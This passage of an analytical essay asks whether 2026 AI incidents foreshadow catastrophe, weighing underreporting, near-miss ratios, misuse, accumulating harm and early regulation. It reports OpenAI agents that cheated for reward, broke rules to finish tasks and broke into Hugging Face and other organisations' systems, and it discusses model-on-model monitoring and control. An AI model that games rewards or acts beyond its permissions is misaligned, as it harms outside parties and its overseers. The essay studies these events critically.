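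Because reports can arrive late, a lack of reported incidents is even weaker evidence that none occurred. A count of break-ins by AI agents at the end of June 2026 would have missed the Medicare breach and a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. Both came to light only later, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses them to illustrate the danger of underreporting.

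Events can also come in clusters. Suppose a shared fault causes 20 serious events in one night, about once every ten years. The average is still two a year, but about nine years in ten will have no serious events, just as in the safer world. Even if 90% of events become known, a year with no known events is then almost no evidence about which world we live in. The Poisson calculation works best for scattered, unrelated failures, which are also the least likely to add up to a catastrophe.

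### Small incidents as early signs

People who see the incidents of 2026 as early signs of catastrophic risk accept that the harm so far has been limited. They think small and large failures share causes, and that these causes remain and will do more harm as AI becomes more capable or more widely used. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many safety researchers expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, making incidents like the one at Hugging Face much more common and more damaging.

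Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has made the more modest case that OpenAI should publish far more about the Hugging Face attack "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Her case doesn't depend on that forecast, because an incident can be worth studying even if nothing worse would have followed.

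Factory safety managers have long relied on a similar idea. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. The ratio became famous, and many companies concluded that preventing enough small accidents would reduce the large ones in proportion.

Nobody has measured the ratio for AI, so we can't use it to estimate the number of disasters from a count of near misses. For example, OpenAI warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. If the ratio held, counting each organisation as a no-injury accident would predict a third of a major injury, while counting each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would predict more than two. Measuring the ratio would require routine records of near misses, which hardly exist for AI.

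The evidence for the ratio is weak even in factories. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who examined Heinrich's work, could not find the original records, so nobody can check the figures. He also noted that serious injuries had not fallen at the same rate as minor ones. In 2005 a tower overfilled with fuel led to an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City that killed 15 workers. Better shoes and handrails prevent falls but not this kind of accident. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refining processes were safe.

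Heinrich was writing about accidents of the same kind, so his claim was narrower than the version managers adopted, and it is still reasonable. If a worker often slips on the same wet step, someone will probably break a hip there eventually. The number of AI incidents therefore matters less than whether their causes could also produce a catastrophe.

### Whether the causes carry over

Overreliance on AI could contribute to both loss of control and mass-casualty events because it removes a human check. Companies already use models to supervise other models, as OpenAI did in one of the cases it disclosed in October. People who trust this supervision too much could miss a more dangerous agent.

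But overreliance only removes a safeguard, and something else still has to go wrong. At Minab, an old record and a weak review led to more than 150 deaths. Ten times as many deaths in the same way would have required many more bad records. This kind of harm grows with the number of decisions, so it builds slowly compared with a catastrophe. The exception is a single decision that could kill millions, such as a response to a false warning of nuclear attack. No case in the public record shows AI contributing to such a decision, but the Patriot crews of 2003 show how people may behave when a screen shows an incoming missile and they have a minute to decide.

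Misuse has more in common with a mass-casualty attack, because a capable model and a poorly defended target would help an attacker in either case. The argument from slow adoption is also least reassuring about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI.

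Most of the recorded misuse cases did not involve an attacker who wanted to kill large numbers of people. The Monterrey attacker, for example, was stealing data. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple methods, and that their main difficulty is making money from a break-in, not breaking in. Better models may therefore change ordinary cybercrime less than expected. A government at war or a terrorist group doesn't need to make money from an attack, so criminals' behaviour is a poor guide to what such attackers would do with the same tools.

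The later stages of a mass-casualty attack also depend on factors that the recorded cases barely cover. For example, no known case shows AI helping a real attacker obtain, produce and release a pathogen. The misuse cases are reasonable evidence that AI will help more people get into computer networks, but weak evidence about what happens after that.

Unauthorised action by agents has the most in common with loss of control. Everything that went wrong in the Hugging Face case, from the rewarded cheating to the late detection, could happen again with a more capable agent. However, the known agents broke rules to finish tasks, did not hide well, and are not shown in the published accounts trying to gain lasting power over people. People could also stop these agents after noticing the problem, which would not be possible in an irreversible loss of control.

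Many sceptics reply that the incidents mostly show bad security. The Korea Times blames flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can reduce with known practices, such as secure test environments and continuous monitoring. Breakthrough Journal compares the incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to find out where it fails. The comparison fits what happened inside the test, but OpenAI's agents also got into other people's systems, whereas test pilots normally fly where a crash will hurt nobody else.

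The security explanation is probably right about how OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but neglect of known precautions could also cause larger accidents. OpenAI had money, expert staff and good reason to protect its reputation, yet it resumed testing without understanding the earlier warning signs. Narayanan and Kapoor think that known methods of control would have stopped the attack, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that will need serious investment.

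The argument that past incidents are early signs of later ones is strongest for unauthorised actions by AI agents, but only as a basis for expecting more incidents of the same kind, not a particular catastrophe. The argument would be weaker if, over a year or two, companies ran far more agents, outsiders checked the logs, and break-ins became rarer.

### Harm that accumulates

All of this assumes that a catastrophe would be one large event. Many writers on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, assume this too. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that is bad in total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this overlooks another path, in which smaller AI harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, build up gradually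 until they pass a critical threshold.

For smaller harms to add up to a catastrophe, they have to do lasting damage that makes society less able to cope with the next harm. There also has to be a point beyond which recovery fails. An invented example shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose a country's engineers can rebuild 12 wrecked pumping stations a year. If AI faults wreck 10 a year, the engineers can keep up for decades. If the faults wreck 15 a year, the backlog grows by three a year and reaches 30 after ten years, although no single year looks much worse than the one before. If the remaining stations have to work harder to make up for the broken ones, they will fail more often too, and the backlog will grow faster.

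This suggests checking whether damage is growing faster than people can repair it. There is little sign of that in the infrastructure cases. Braham's water plant restarted after about two hours, Waymo resumed service the next day, and the French shops lost a great deal of food but could still sell food.

Unrepaired software flaws are a more plausible candidate, because owners of industrial equipment install fixes slowly. If AI finds flaws faster than utilities can fix them, the number of easy targets will rise even in a year without a serious attack. A yearly survey of how many controllers run outdated software might show this rise, but a database of incidents would not.

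Narayanan and Kapoor share some of Kasirzadeh's concern. In their 2025 essay, they argue that if AI is a normal technology, systemic harms such as job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power become far more important than catastrophic misalignment. But they think these harms are unlikely to be existential. They also note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests.

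The history of the internet is perhaps the best evidence against the view that damage accumulates. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that attackers briefly had such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The damage didn't keep building up, because companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, and paid people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals and power grids that lack good defences, and argue that governments will have to pay for much of the repair.

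Kasirzadeh's argument is hard to test because nobody knows where the threshold is, and almost any amount of harm could fall just below it. The record of military and infrastructure failures also leaves out most of the social harms that the argument is about, so it cannot confirm or refute the argument as a whole.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

The International AI Safety Report, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepare for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when the harm comes. The Korea Times cites the same report to show that experts have reached no consensus on extinction. That is a fair use of the report, since governments would not face the dilemma if experts agreed.

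How serious the dilemma is depends on how long before a catastrophe clear warnings come and how long safeguards take to build. Waiting is fairly safe if the warnings come early and the safeguards take little time, but it is dangerous if the safeguards would not be ready before the catastrophe.

Some safeguards take much longer to introduce than others. Within months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had real-time monitoring that let it report another break-in within 48 hours. But the rules that would keep American data centres connected through brief voltage dips are not due until 2027, about three years after the disconnections of July 2024. Regulators would probably need as long to write rules for AI that controlled part of the grid. The delay over data centres was tolerable because the grid coped with a larger loss in the meantime, but a three-year delay after a first warning about a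 self-spreading attack might not be tolerable.

*Radical Optionality*, a paper on LawAI's site, makes the strongest version of this case. It argues that society can't wait until transformative AI exists to prepare for it, because governments will need years to build the capacity to govern it. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It assumes, without trying to justify the assumption, that there is a real possibility of such AI within ten years. A reader who rejects that assumption has much less reason to hurry, though the point about slow institutions would still apply to dangers from weaker systems.

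The best reply is Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, in the 2026 essay, that restrictions based on expected harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on harm that has happened, especially when less restrictive alternatives exist. They are also wary of rules that burden toolmakers for what criminals might do, or that bypass the normal process of making law. One of their examples is encryption. The US government treated it as a danger, controlled its export and proposed ways to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

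Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI would give defenders much time. Nuclear treaties could rely on the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, limiting access to powerful models would delay attackers by months, while some defences take years to put in place. Still, a few months could help a water company that only needs to change its passwords, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early access for defenders could be useful.

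Their alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include testing the defences of hospitals and power grids, screening DNA orders more carefully, and building early warning systems. Most of these measures would be worth having even if catastrophic AI never arrives, so governments could adopt them without agreeing on how likely it is. This removes much of the dilemma for cheap precautions, but not for costly ones, such as a pause in development or a ban on releasing certain models, which would be hard to justify if the danger turned out to be small.

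Kapoor and Narayanan's case against early restrictions depends on governments building resilience early. They say the US government has done little of this work, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide money. If governments don't improve, they warn, a crisis may force them into measures that are both harsher and less effective.
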